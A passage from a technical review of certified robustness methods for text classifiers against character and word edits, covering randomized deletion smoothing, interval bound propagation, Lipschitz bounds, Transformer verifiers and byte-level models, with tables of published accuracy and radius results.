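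1. Split the text into units.
2. Make 1,000 copies. In each copy, delete every unit with probability p, independently of the others, and join the rest.
3. Run the base classifier on the copies. The most frequent label is the prediction.
4. Make 4,000 new copies and count the labels again. From these counts, compute a lower confidence bound on the share of the top label and an upper confidence bound on the share of the runner-up.
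5. Insert the two bounds into the radius formula.

Step 4 uses new copies because reusing the first sample would overstate the support for a label that won the first vote partly by luck. If the two batches have different winners, CERT-ED reports a radius of zero.

A model trained on complete texts does poorly when most of the words are missing. Huang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the base classifier on texts with random deletions.

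### How far an edit can move the vote

"The lower bound" and "the lozer bound" have the common subsequence "the", "bound". If we use the same coin flips to delete words from a copy of each text, "the" stays in both copies or in neither, and so does "bound". A third flip removes both "lower" and "lozer" with probability p, which makes the two copies identical. At p = 0.9, the base classifier therefore gives both copies the same label at least 90% of the time, so no label's share can differ by more than 10 percentage points between the two texts.

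For two texts that are r edits apart, at most r coins decide about units outside the common subsequence. All of these units disappear with probability at least p^r, so each label's share can change by at most 1 − p^r. Let a be the share of the top label and b the share of the runner-up. After r edits, the top share is at least a − (1 − p^r), and every other share is at most b + (1 − p^r). The label cannot change as long as

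a − b > 2(1 − p^r).

Solving for r gives the certified radius of CERT-ED:

r = log_p((2 + b − a)/2), rounded down.

The published proof pairs each way of deleting units from one text with a way of deleting units from the other that leaves the same string. It then shows that substitutions are the adversary's best choice. The resulting bound is safe but not necessarily the best possible, so the smoothed classifier may be robust to more edits than the formula certifies. Huang and colleagues explain that the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the usual tool for finding the exact worst case, is intractable for edit distance.

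The same reasoning explains why an adversary who can only insert words is so much weaker. With vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and p = 0.9, the certified radius against insertions alone is 21. If someone has added 21 words to a message, deletion removes all of them in 0.9^21, or 10.9%, of the copies, leaving the same copies the original message would have produced. Only 5% of all copies received another label. Even if all of those were among the 10.9%, the top label would still have 54% of the original message's vote.

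### What the formula allows

With shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the fraction (2 + b − a)/2 is 0.55. Its logarithm to base 0.9 is 5.67, so the radius is 5. To base 0.8 it is 2.68, so the radius is 2. A unanimous vote gives the largest radius that the formula allows:

| Deletion rate p | Radius with shares 0.95 and 0.05 | Radius with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
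| 0.95 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 68 |

The limit exists because an adversary who changes r units may control every copy that keeps at least one of them. Once such copies make up half of the total, the adversary could decide the vote, however good the model is. Certifying robustness to a single edit therefore requires a deletion rate of at least 0.5.

In practice, the deletion rate has to be slightly above 50%. Even if all 4,000 copies agree, the confidence bounds on the two shares are about 0.999 and 0.001, just short of what is required to certify a radius of 1 at 50%. In the CERT-ED experiments, the median radius was 0 on all five datasets at a rate of 50%, and 1 on all five at 60%.

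RS-Del can increase the radius for one label at the expense of another by changing the voting threshold. Suppose a spam filter with p = 0.9 flags a message when at least 20% of its copies look like spam. If all copies look like spam, the message keeps its label for up to 15 word edits, because 0.9^15 is just above 0.2. For a message with no spam votes, the radius drops to 2. This suits a filter whose adversaries want spam to get through and have little reason to get legitimate mail blocked. The drawback is that legitimate messages with a few suspicious words are more likely to reach the 20% threshold.

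### Characters or words

Deleting characters gives a radius in characters. Deleting words gives a radius in words, which covers half as many arbitrary character edits because changing a space can affect two words. Even so, deleting words leaves the text much more readable. The table shows the lowest deletion rate at which each method can certify a given number of character edits, assuming a unanimous vote.

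| Arbitrary character edits | Characters to delete | Five-letter words left intact | Words to delete | Words left intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.2% | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 79% | 0.04% | 89% | 11% |

Deleting half the characters of "the lower bound" might leave "th oeron", which the tokenizer would split into fragments that have little relation to the original tokens. At a 90% deletion rate, a five-letter word survives intact in one of 100,000 copies. Deleting whole words at the same rate leaves one word in ten untouched and certifies robustness to up to 6 word edits, and therefore to 3 arbitrary character edits.

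Fine-tuning could teach a model to use scattered letters to some extent, but the experiments with CERT-ED and in *AdaptDel* all delete whole words. Published results for text classifiers with character deletion seem to be rare, if any exist, so the accuracy figures for word deletion may not carry over to character deletion.

### Deleting bytes from executable files

Deletion of very small units does work when the input is long enough. In the RS-Del experiments, Huang and colleagues deleted single bytes from Windows programs before passing them to MalConv, a convolutional network that detects malware. On the Sleipnir2 dataset, MalConv had an accuracy of 98.9% without smoothing. The smoothed versions did as follows:

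| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median radius in bytes | Radius with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or close to the limit at every deletion rate, so the vote was nearly unanimous for at least half of the files. Better training could hardly have increased these medians, but changing the voting threshold raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at a rate of 99.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

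Files in this dataset are typically a few hundred kilobytes long, so more than a thousand bytes remain after the program deletes 99.5% of each file. A 200-character message would keep one character. Results also vary between malware datasets. On VTFeed, a second dataset, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% when the program deleted 99% of the bytes.

### Deleting words from text

For CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a Transformer with a byte-level BPE tokenizer, and deleted whitespace-separated words. Each table cell gives the accuracy and the median certified radius, measured in words.

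| Dataset (average words) | No smoothing | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (38) | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5% | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2% | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
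| SatNews (385) | 94.2% | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

Spam detection is the easiest case. Deleting 95% of the words leaves about 11 in an average e-mail, and the classifier is still almost as accurate as on full texts. The classifier's median certified radius of 10 words covers 5 arbitrary character edits.

Accuracy on short texts is poor at high deletion rates. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies of an average AG-News item contain no words. The base classifier gives every empty copy the same label, so that label wins the vote for nearly any article. Accuracy is 25%, the same as guessing among the four topics. The resulting classifier is extremely robust only because its output almost never depends on the input.

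Text length also matters within a dataset. At a deletion rate of 90%, smoothing lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on the shortest quarter of AG-News items, which average 27 words, and by 2.8 points on the longest quarter, which average 51. The median certificate covers as many texts as a radius of about 2 words would in the shortest quarter and about 4 in the longest.

RanMASK replaces words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, so a masked copy always has as many positions as the original text. RanMASK certifies only substitutions because a masked copy of a 10-word text can never equal a masked copy of an 11-word text.

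Masking words instead of deleting them keeps their positions, which helps on short texts. At a rate of 90% on AG-News, RanMASK had an accuracy of 92.4% and a median radius of 4 substitutions, compared with 91.7% and 3 edits for CERT-ED. On long texts, the many mask symbols seem to reduce accuracy. With 95% of the words masked, accuracy on IMDB was 50%, the same as random guessing, compared with 86% when the same share of words was deleted.

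### Results under a character attack

DeepWordBug is an attack that looks for the words with the most influence on a prediction and changes characters inside them. Huang and colleagues ran it on 1,000 texts from each dataset, with 90% of the words deleted or masked. These are the shares of texts that each classifier still labelled correctly after the attack:

| Dataset | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED | CERT-ED before the attack |
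|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 43.5% | 47.7% | 56.9% | 92.0% |
| IMDB | 30.0% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 87.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 80.2% | 92.1% | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| LUN | 78.5% | 90.5% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
| SatNews | 61.4% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 93.2% |

The attack still succeeded on more than a third of the AG-News texts that CERT-ED had classified correctly. This is consistent with the certificates, because the attack may change more words than the certified radius covers. The accuracy that remains under this attack isn't guaranteed, since a stronger attack could lower it.

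*AdaptDel* later compared CERT-ED with FreeLB, an adversarial training method that gives no certificate. On 200 SpamAssassin e-mails, the DeepWordBug attack reduced FreeLB's accuracy from 97% to 79.5% and CERT-ED's from 97% to 94.5%. The gap after the attack was much smaller on IMDB, where FreeLB's accuracy was 48.5% and CERT-ED's was 54%.

### Adapting the deletion rate to the length

Since long texts tolerate more deletion, a fixed rate deletes too little from them or too much from short ones. The AdaptDel method, from November 2025, aims to keep about the same number of words from every long text. It deletes each word of an n-word text with probability

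max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where p_min is the lowest rate allowed and k is the number of words to keep on average. For SpamAssassin with p_min = 0.9, k is 23. A 230-word e-mail then loses 90% of its words and a 460-word e-mail loses 95%.

The proof is harder because inserting a word lengthens the text and changes the deletion rate for every word, so the original and edited texts no longer produce matching copies with equal probability. The difference depends on how many words survive, and finding the worst-case base classifier becomes a knapsack problem. The resulting bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence. Certifying a radius therefore requires checking each combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts, rather than every edited text.

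In the published pseudocode for length-dependent rates, the search returns the first radius that fails, but the accompanying description says it should return the one before it. An implementation that follows the pseudocode would overstate radii by one.

The AdaptDel+ variant groups texts by length and uses training data to tune how many words to keep for each group. The table cells show accuracy and the mean certified radius in words. CERT-ED and AdaptDel are both based on a 90% deletion rate.

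| Dataset | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (five star ratings) | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

*AdaptDel* reports that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts with AdaptDel+ than with CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate. Adapting the rate helps, but trying a few fixed rates first would capture most of this gain, because much of it comes from deleting more words. On SpamAssassin, the median certificate covers about 10^39 texts with CERT-ED at 90%, 10^67 with CERT-ED at 95%, and 10^73 with AdaptDel+. On LUN, the figures are 10^38, 10^61 and 10^67. CERT-ED at 95% is also about a percentage point more accurate than AdaptDel+ on both datasets.

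### What it costs to run

Certifying a text takes 5,000 runs of the base classifier. On an A100 GPU, CERT-ED needed 2.4 seconds for an average AG-News item and 5.8 seconds for a SatNews article. RanMASK needed 4.0 and 17.8 seconds, because its copies stay at full length.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system has to run the vote on every message, even when nobody wants a certificate. With 1,000 copies per message, the vote takes about half a second for a short news item. A service that classifies a million such items a day would need five or six GPUs for a model that otherwise needs a small fraction of one.

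Using fewer copies takes less compute but makes the deployed label less reliable near the edge of the ball. In the example with shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and p = 0.9, the formula guarantees the correct label only 54% of the vote after five word edits. In that worst case, a vote among 1,000 copies picks the wrong label about one time in 200, and a vote among 100 copies does so nearly one time in five. The certificate concerns the exact shares, so it remains valid even when a small sample gives the wrong label. The attack experiments above used 100 copies, so sampling error may explain some of the successful attacks.

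### When one word decides

"The film is now worth seeing" and "The film is not worth seeing" differ by one letter. A classifier that labels both correctly has a certified radius of zero at both, whatever certification method is used. Huang and colleagues make the same point with "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat".

Smoothing tends to get such cases wrong instead of declining to certify them. At p = 0.9, the decisive word is missing from 90% of the copies, so the vote shares for the two film sentences differ by at most 10 points. If one label leads by more than 20 points for either sentence, both sentences get that label, so a certificate for either one means that one of the two is misclassified.

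SpamAssassin and IMDB texts have nearly the same average length, but at a deletion rate of 90% the median radius is 6 words for spam and 2 for film reviews. Much of the difference between the datasets is probably due to the fact that signs of spam or fake news tend to occur throughout a text, while a review's verdict may depend on a single adjective. The Yelp task is harder still, because the classifier has to tell neighbouring star ratings apart. Smoothing lowered its accuracy from 69% to 56–59%, and at least half of the reviews did not get both a correct label and a radius above zero.

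### Smoothing for large language models

The proof also covers a large language model behind an online service, as long as each answer depends only on the copy sent and the provider doesn't change the model. Accuracy is harder to maintain, because the user often cannot fine-tune the model to cope with missing words.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to keep the copies readable instead. Their method, published in December 2025, first uses a language model to rank the words of a text by importance and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. It then makes 1,000 copies, replacing a random selection of these words with synonyms in each. It groups copies with similar meanings and counts only the votes of the largest group. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier, the average radius was 1.58 on SST-2, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

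These radii count word substitutions in the shortened text. The certificate doesn't cover an inserted space or any typo that changes which words the language model keeps, so it gives no radius for character edits to the text that a user types.

The guarantee has gaps even for substitutions:

- The bound contains a factor for how often a changed word alters the model's answer. Wang and colleagues estimate this factor from the vote on the original text, under an assumption of independence, instead of bounding it for every possible substitution.
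- The proof treats two copies as identical once the program has replaced all the changed words. But the replacements are synonyms of the words they replace. A copy of "a good film" may contain "fine" where a copy of "a bad film" contains "poor", so the edit is still visible. A mask symbol or a deletion would hide it.
- The proof bounds how far the vote can shift among all copies, while the radius uses the vote within the largest group. An edit could change which group is the largest.

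The reported radii are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as certificates. The method did reasonably well as a practical defence. On the open model Vicuna, the DeepWordBug attack succeeded against 27% of AG-News texts and 31% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 43% and 47% when the defence was RanMASK.

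## Deterministic certificates for classifiers that read characters

If every character is its own token, one character edit is one token edit, so the amplification constant is 1 and a certificate only has to bound the network. Interval bound propagation computes limits for each layer's output. LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, bounds how much the label scores can change per edit. Neither method uses random samples, but the published tests use very small networks. LipsLev's bound also needs a larger constant for insertions and deletions than the paper gives.

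### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) sets a lower and an upper limit on every coordinate of the input embeddings and passes these limits through the network layer by layer.

For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, let l and u be the lower and upper limits of the input. Let W⁺ be W with all negative weights set to zero, and W⁻ be W with all positive weights set to zero. The output then lies between

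W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A negative weight swaps the limits because it makes a larger input give a smaller output. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1. Its lowest value is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.4, and its highest is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6. After ReLU, the limits are 0 and 1.6.

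The prediction holds throughout the box if the predicted label's lower limit is above every other label's upper limit. If the labels' ranges overlap, the prediction may still hold, because IBP treats the outputs of a layer as independent, which can make the ranges too wide. For example, if two neurons copy the same input between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP allows anything from −1 to 1. These errors tend to build up from layer to layer.

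If an edit can put any letter at any position, the box contains every text of the same length, because it cannot encode a limit of one changed position. For "lower", that is 11,881,376 strings, including "zzzzz", and a classifier could be certified only if it gave them all the same label. The box cannot represent insertions or deletions, because they change the length.

### Keyboard typos

The 2019 method of Huang and colleagues avoids the oversized box by allowing only typos that replace a character with one next to it on the keyboard, and by building the box only after the first layer. It generates every variant of the text with one typo, runs each through the first layer, and records the lowest and highest value of each output. It then applies ordinary IBP to the remaining layers. The first layer is a convolution, which applies the same filters to every window of 5 or 10 neighbouring characters.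 The limits for a window therefore reflect one typo at a time rather than typos at all its positions at once.

To cover up to δ typos, the program multiplies each typo's change to the embeddings by δ before running the first layer. This is safe because a convolution adds the effects of separate typos, and the sum of δ effects cannot exceed δ times the largest one.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the box as built one step later, after pooling combines the outputs of all windows into a single vector. This gives tighter limits for one typo, because a box built before pooling allows a typo in every window at once. With several typos, however, multiplying the embedding changes is no longer safe if the box comes after ReLU and pooling. Suppose two windows each have the value 1, and a typo in either lowers its value to 0. Two typos, one in each window, reduce the pooled sum from 2 to 0. Doubling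 one typo's effect gives −1 in one window, which ReLU turns into 0, so the calculated sum is 1 and the box excludes the true sum of 0. Huang and colleagues' published formula avoids this problem by taking the limits directly after the first layer.

They also trained their networks for verification. The training loss combines the usual error with the error on worst-case scores, in which the correct label gets its lower limit and all other labels get their upper limits. The second part's weight rises from 0 to 75% during training. The table shows accuracy on clean text and the share of texts that the network labels correctly under every allowed combination of typos, found by exhaustive checking:

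| Training | SST, clean | SST, up to 3 typos | AG-News, clean | AG-News, up to 2 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 72.0% |
| With adversarial typos | 79.0% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 81.6% |
| With IBP limits | 74.2% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

Accuracy under the attack used for adversarial training greatly overstated robustness. On SST, the adversarially trained network kept 74.9% accuracy under that attack, but only 25.8% under exhaustive checking. In one example that the attack missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you 've seen them a million times" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

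IBP training reduces accuracy only slightly here, but each letter has only one permitted replacement. Counting the original, a text therefore has at most 206 single-typo versions on SST and 722 on AG-News. Allowing insertions, deletions and arbitrary substitutions raises these maximums to 33,742 and 85,686, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider too many for IBP training to be practical.

They adapted IBP to certify one arbitrary edit. Their program runs every text within one edit of the input through the convolution and pooling, then builds a box around the resulting vectors. Pooled vectors have the same size for texts of any length, so the method can handle insertions and deletions. But the program processes as many texts as exhaustive checking does and gets a less exact answer. It also certifies only one edit, because scaling up the effect of one edit does not work for insertions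 and deletions.

### A distance for sequences of vectors

LipsLev needs to measure how far an edit's effect spreads inside the network, where the characters have become vectors. Levenshtein distance only distinguishes equal symbols from different ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use the ERP distance, which assigns each operation a cost that depends on the vectors:

- Inserting or deleting a vector costs its norm, ‖a‖.
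- Replacing vector a with vector b costs ‖a − b‖.

The distance is the smallest total change needed to turn one sequence into the other. For sequences of single numbers, the distance from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 2) is 1, because deleting the 1 counts as a change of 1. Comparing position by position would give 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, because the deletion moves the 2 from third place to second.

If each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the norm is the largest absolute coordinate, ERP distance equals Levenshtein distance. Inserting a zero vector doesn't change the distance, so neither do the zeros that a convolution adds at both ends of the text.

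### The Lipschitz bound and the radius

The LipsLev classifier consists of an embedding table, one or more convolutional layers with ReLU, a sum over all positions, and an output layer. The published bound for the score difference between labels y and z is

G = ‖w_y − w_z‖ × M(K) × M(E),

with one factor M(K) for each convolutional layer.

M(E) limits how much one edit can change the embeddings. It is the larger of the maximum norm of any character's embedding and the maximum distance between two embeddings. M(K) is ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, where K₁ to K_q are the weight matrices that a filter of width q applies to the q characters in its window. ReLU and the sum over positions each have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The vectors w_y and w_z are the output weights of the two labels. If the other norms are ℓp norms, w_y − w_z is measured in the ℓr norm, where 1/p + 1/r = 1.

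For each competing label, the program divides the score difference by G and rounds down. The smallest result is the certified radius. If the division is exact, the bound still allows a tie, so one should subtract 1.

Here is an example in which all numbers are invented. Let M(E) be 1.5, and let a filter of width 3 have the norms 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, so that M(K) = 1.6. A news text gets these scores:

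| Label | Score | Lead of "sport" | Distance between output weights | G | Lead divided by G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sport | 5.0 | | | | |
| world | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| business | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 2.6 |

The published radius is 2. "Business" limits it even though "world" has the second-highest score, because one edit can change the lead over "business" by more. A second convolutional layer with the same M(K) would raise G for "business" to 1.92 and reduce the radius to 1.

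### A gap for insertions and deletions

The published constant is correct for substitutions but can be too small for insertions and deletions. One counterexample has an alphabet of a and b with embeddings 0.5 and −0.5, one filter of width 10 with alternating weights 1, −1, 1, −1, …, and output weights that differ by 1 between the two labels. Then M(E) = 1, M(K) = 10 and G = 10. The score difference for the 19-letter text abab…a is 47.5. Deleting the tenth letter lowers it to 32.5, a change of 15, which is more than G.

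The deletion shifts the rest of the text, so windows that span the gap now combine different letters. The proof compares the sequences separately for each of the filter's weights and uses the best alignment each time. But the layer's output allows only one alignment for all the weights.

With a single convolutional layer, a larger constant closes the gap. Choose a position c in the filter and replace M(K) with

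(1 + |1 − c|)‖K₁‖ + … + (1 + |q − c|)‖K_q‖.

We can see why this is enough by inserting one character. The edited text has q windows that contain it, and the original has q − 1 windows that span the same spot. We pair each window in which the new character comes after position c with an original window that starts with the same characters, and each window in which it comes before c with an original window that ends with the same characters. This leaves one new window unpaired. Adding up the largest possible differences gives the formula. Any c is valid, so we can use the one that gives the smallest total.

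In the news example, c = 2 gives 2.4 instead of 1.6, and the radius drops from 2 to 1. If all the matrices have equal norms, the constant grows by a factor of 2.2 for a filter of width 5 and 3.5 for one of width 10. For width 10, the factor is at most 5.5.

### Training with normalized layers

A network trained in the usual way has a constant far too large for a useful radius. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps the published G at 1 or below. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes layers with a constant of 1 as the most common design in this field. To find out whether another approach would work better, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained networks without this division and added a penalty on G to the training loss instead. These are the results on 1,000 held-out SST-2 texts with the ℓ2 norm:

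| Training | Accuracy | Published G | Certified by the published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.2% | 129.1 | 0.0% |
| Penalty 0.01 | 81.6% | 8.8 | 0.1% |
| Penalty 0.1 | 57.5% | 0.1 | 34.1% |
| Normalized layers | 66.6% | 1.0 | 7.2% |

The penalty of 0.1 has the best result in the last column, but a classifier that always gives the same answer is right 55.7% of the time. Normalizing the layers gives a more useful classifier, though it is still much less accurate than one trained the ordinary way. After training, one can fold the divisions into the weights, so they don't slow the classifier down.

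Both clean and certified accuracy fell as the number of convolutional layers rose from one to four. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspect that the training signal weakens as it passes through the normalized layers.

### Results on four datasets

The main experiments use one convolutional layer with 100 filters and average the results over three training runs. They use the first 1,000 test texts of each dataset, except for Fake-News, where the slower methods limited them to 50 articles. For each dataset, the table shows the norm with which LipsLev certified the most texts at one edit. Apart from clean accuracy, each figure counts texts that are correctly labelled and robust according to the named method.

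| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exhaustive, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits | Correct after a 2-edit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% | 46.47% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% | 26.11% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% | 79.33% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% | 59.77% |

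The LipsLev columns use the published constant, so their certificates are proven only for substitutions. The larger constant would lower the figures by an amount that depends on the trained filters. The totals show no false certificates, since LipsLev always certifies fewer texts than survive exhaustive checking or the attack, but individual texts could still be falsely certified.

Some Fake-News certificates are large enough to stay above zero after the correction. In a larger test on 1,000 articles, 15.83% had a published radius of at least 6. Even with the worst factor of 5.5, these articles still have a radius of at least 1.

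The IMDB results deserve less weight because the first 1,000 reviews probably almost all have the same label. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied RS-Del, which deletes characters at random, to the same IMDB classifier, its accuracy fell to 6.9%. Even a classifier that always gave one label would score about 50% on a balanced two-label test.

RS-Del also did badly on AG-News, where it reached 48% accuracy and certified under 5% of texts at one edit. On SST-2 it certified 21%, slightly more than LipsLev, but its accuracy was only 56%, about the same as always predicting the same class. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage because these networks were never trained on texts with missing characters.

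Longer texts are easier to certify. With the ℓ2 norm, the AG-News texts that LipsLev certified at one edit averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228. On SST-2, the averages were 127 and 98.

For the classifiers in the table, exhaustive checking took 2.3 seconds per text on SST-2, 29 seconds on AG-News, 130 seconds on IMDB and 979 seconds on Fake-News. IBP took slightly longer in every case, while LipsLev needed 2 to 14 milliseconds. These times make LipsLev about 900 to 140,000 times faster than exhaustive checking, although the paper describes it as four to seven orders of magnitude faster.

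For a single edit, exhaustive checking is therefore the better choice if half a minute per news item is acceptable. It certifies every robust text, needs no Lipschitz constant, and works equally well on networks without normalized layers. LipsLev becomes worth considering at two edits, because the largest AG-News ball would then contain billions of texts, but using the corrected constant also matters most there.

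### What the accuracy costs

RoBERTa, the fine-tuned subword model from the smoothing experiments, labels 94.8% of AG-News texts correctly without smoothing, 20 points more than the LipsLev classifier. Reading characters accounts for only a small part of this gap. Huang and colleagues' similarly small character network reached 89.5% with normal training and 87.6% with IBP training. Most of the gap seems to come from keeping the LipsLev classifier's Lipschitz constant low.

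The pattern on film reviews is similar. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) report 80.9% on SST for TinyBERT, a four-layer subword model, in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. The normally trained character network reached 79.8% and the best LipsLev classifier 69.95%, although the test sets may not be identical.

The LipsLev classifier mislabels a quarter of unedited AG-News texts. For a filter that mostly receives unedited messages, those errors would probably outweigh the benefit of the certificates.

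### Why LipsLev does not extend to Transformers

Besides the tokenizer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues name two obstacles to certifying Transformers in this way. One is that Transformers without a tokenizer do poorly on character-level tasks such as classifying IMDB reviews. They base this on a 2021 benchmark, which is weak evidence about more recent byte-level models.

The other obstacle is that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. At each position, attention computes the dot product of a query vector with the key vector of every position. Softmax turns these products into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the positions' value vectors. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, but the products have no finite constant because the queries and keys both depend on the input.

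A case with two positions shows this. Let their embeddings be the numbers 0 and t, and let queries, keys and values all equal the embeddings. The output at the first position is t/2. If the first embedding moves slightly away from 0, that output changes t²/4 + 1/2 times as fast. This factor is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100, so no constant bounds it for all inputs.

A trained classifier has a finite list of character embeddings, so its inputs are bounded and a finite Lipschitz constant may exist for them. Work on images either changes the attention layer to make it Lipschitz or computes a local constant around one input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider these solutions difficult to transfer to Levenshtein distance. One difficulty is that a character affects at most ten neighbouring outputs in a convolution but can affect every output in attention, so the total change from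 one edit may grow with the length of the text.

### What current Transformer verifiers cover

Other verifiers compute bounds around one input, as IBP does, rather than a global constant, but their bounds are tighter than IBP's. BuFFeT, the method of Liu and colleagues, improves the bounds on the products inside attention. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. An earlier verifier always used the first of these bounds. BuFFeT uses a weighted mix of the two and searches for the weights that give the best final bound.

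BuFFeT was tested on Transformers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT. The largest change it could certify was up to 3.6 times the earlier verifier's maximum on six-layer Transformers, and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT.

In these tests, a change moves the embedding of one word by at most a distance ε. This bound could cover a substitution if ε is large enough to reach the replacement's embedding. But no value of ε covers a typo that turns `lower` into `lo`, `z`, `er`, because it replaces one embedding with three. Liu and colleagues nevertheless mention changed tokenization among the attacks that such certificates address within this distance.

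*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies single attention heads, each of which computes one set of attention weights, and tests all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model. Finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard if the query and keys can vary within boxes, even with only two tokens. If each position instead has a list of permitted tokens, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently. This comes close to certifying substitutions, but the number of positions is fixed, and the bound applies to one head rather than a whole classifier.

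The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes a Transformer benchmark based on images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks, one with two layers and one with three, which label about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The verifiers must show that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. The networks divide each image into a fixed number of patches, so the input length never changes.

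A fixed-length verifier could still cover insertions in a character-level model by treating each possible edit position as a separate case. In each case the length is known and only one position varies, so the box contains no texts with edits elsewhere. A 200-character text has 200 positions for a substitution and 201 for an insertion, so it needs 401 verifier calls, plus one ordinary network run for each of the 200 possible deletions. Exhaustive checking over 95 characters needs about 38,000 network runs. The approach saves time if one verifier call takes less time than about 95 runs, and it works only if the verifier's limits stay tight with all 95 characters allowed at the free position. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ataei tests it. It would not help a subword model, because the character at the free position can change how many tokens the network receives.

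## Byte-level language models as a replacement for the tokenizer

The LipsLev classifiers avoid the tokenizer but mislabel a quarter of AG-News texts. Several large pretrained models also avoid it by taking bytes as input, and the best of them are about as accurate as subword models. For these models, a one-byte edit to the text is a single edit to the input, because there are no merge rules.

Processing every byte separately takes a lot of compute, so most byte-level models group the bytes inside the network. If the grouping depends on the text, one inserted letter can still change many groups.

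### Every byte as a separate position

*ByT5* (2021) presents a byte-level counterpart to Google's multilingual subword model mT5. Its encoder gives every byte of the UTF-8 text its own position. Inserting a z into "lower" adds one vector and shifts the later ones by one position. The amplification constant is therefore 1 for byte edits and at most 4 for character edits.

A verifier has the exact input to a byte-level model, so it can treat each edit position as a separate case with a known length and one unknown byte. The obstacle is the size of the network. Liu and colleagues tested their Transformer verifier on models with up to six layers, while one ByT5 variant with 668 million parameters has 36 encoder layers.

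The longer input also takes far more compute. English text has about 4.6 bytes per GPT-2 token, so running the same network on bytes takes about 4.6 times the compute in layers that process each position separately. Attention compares all pairs of positions, so it takes about 21 times as much. More efficient attention solves only part of the problem, because the other layers use most of the compute in large models, as *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) points out.

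*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) compared models with equal compute and training data. Under this constraint, a byte-level Transformer that did not group bytes could have only 210 million parameters, while the subword model had 760 million. The byte-level model averaged 44.1% on seven language benchmarks, and the subword model averaged 53.3%. Removing the limit on how far the byte-level model's attention reached more than doubled its compute but raised its average to only 44.3%.

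### Fixed blocks

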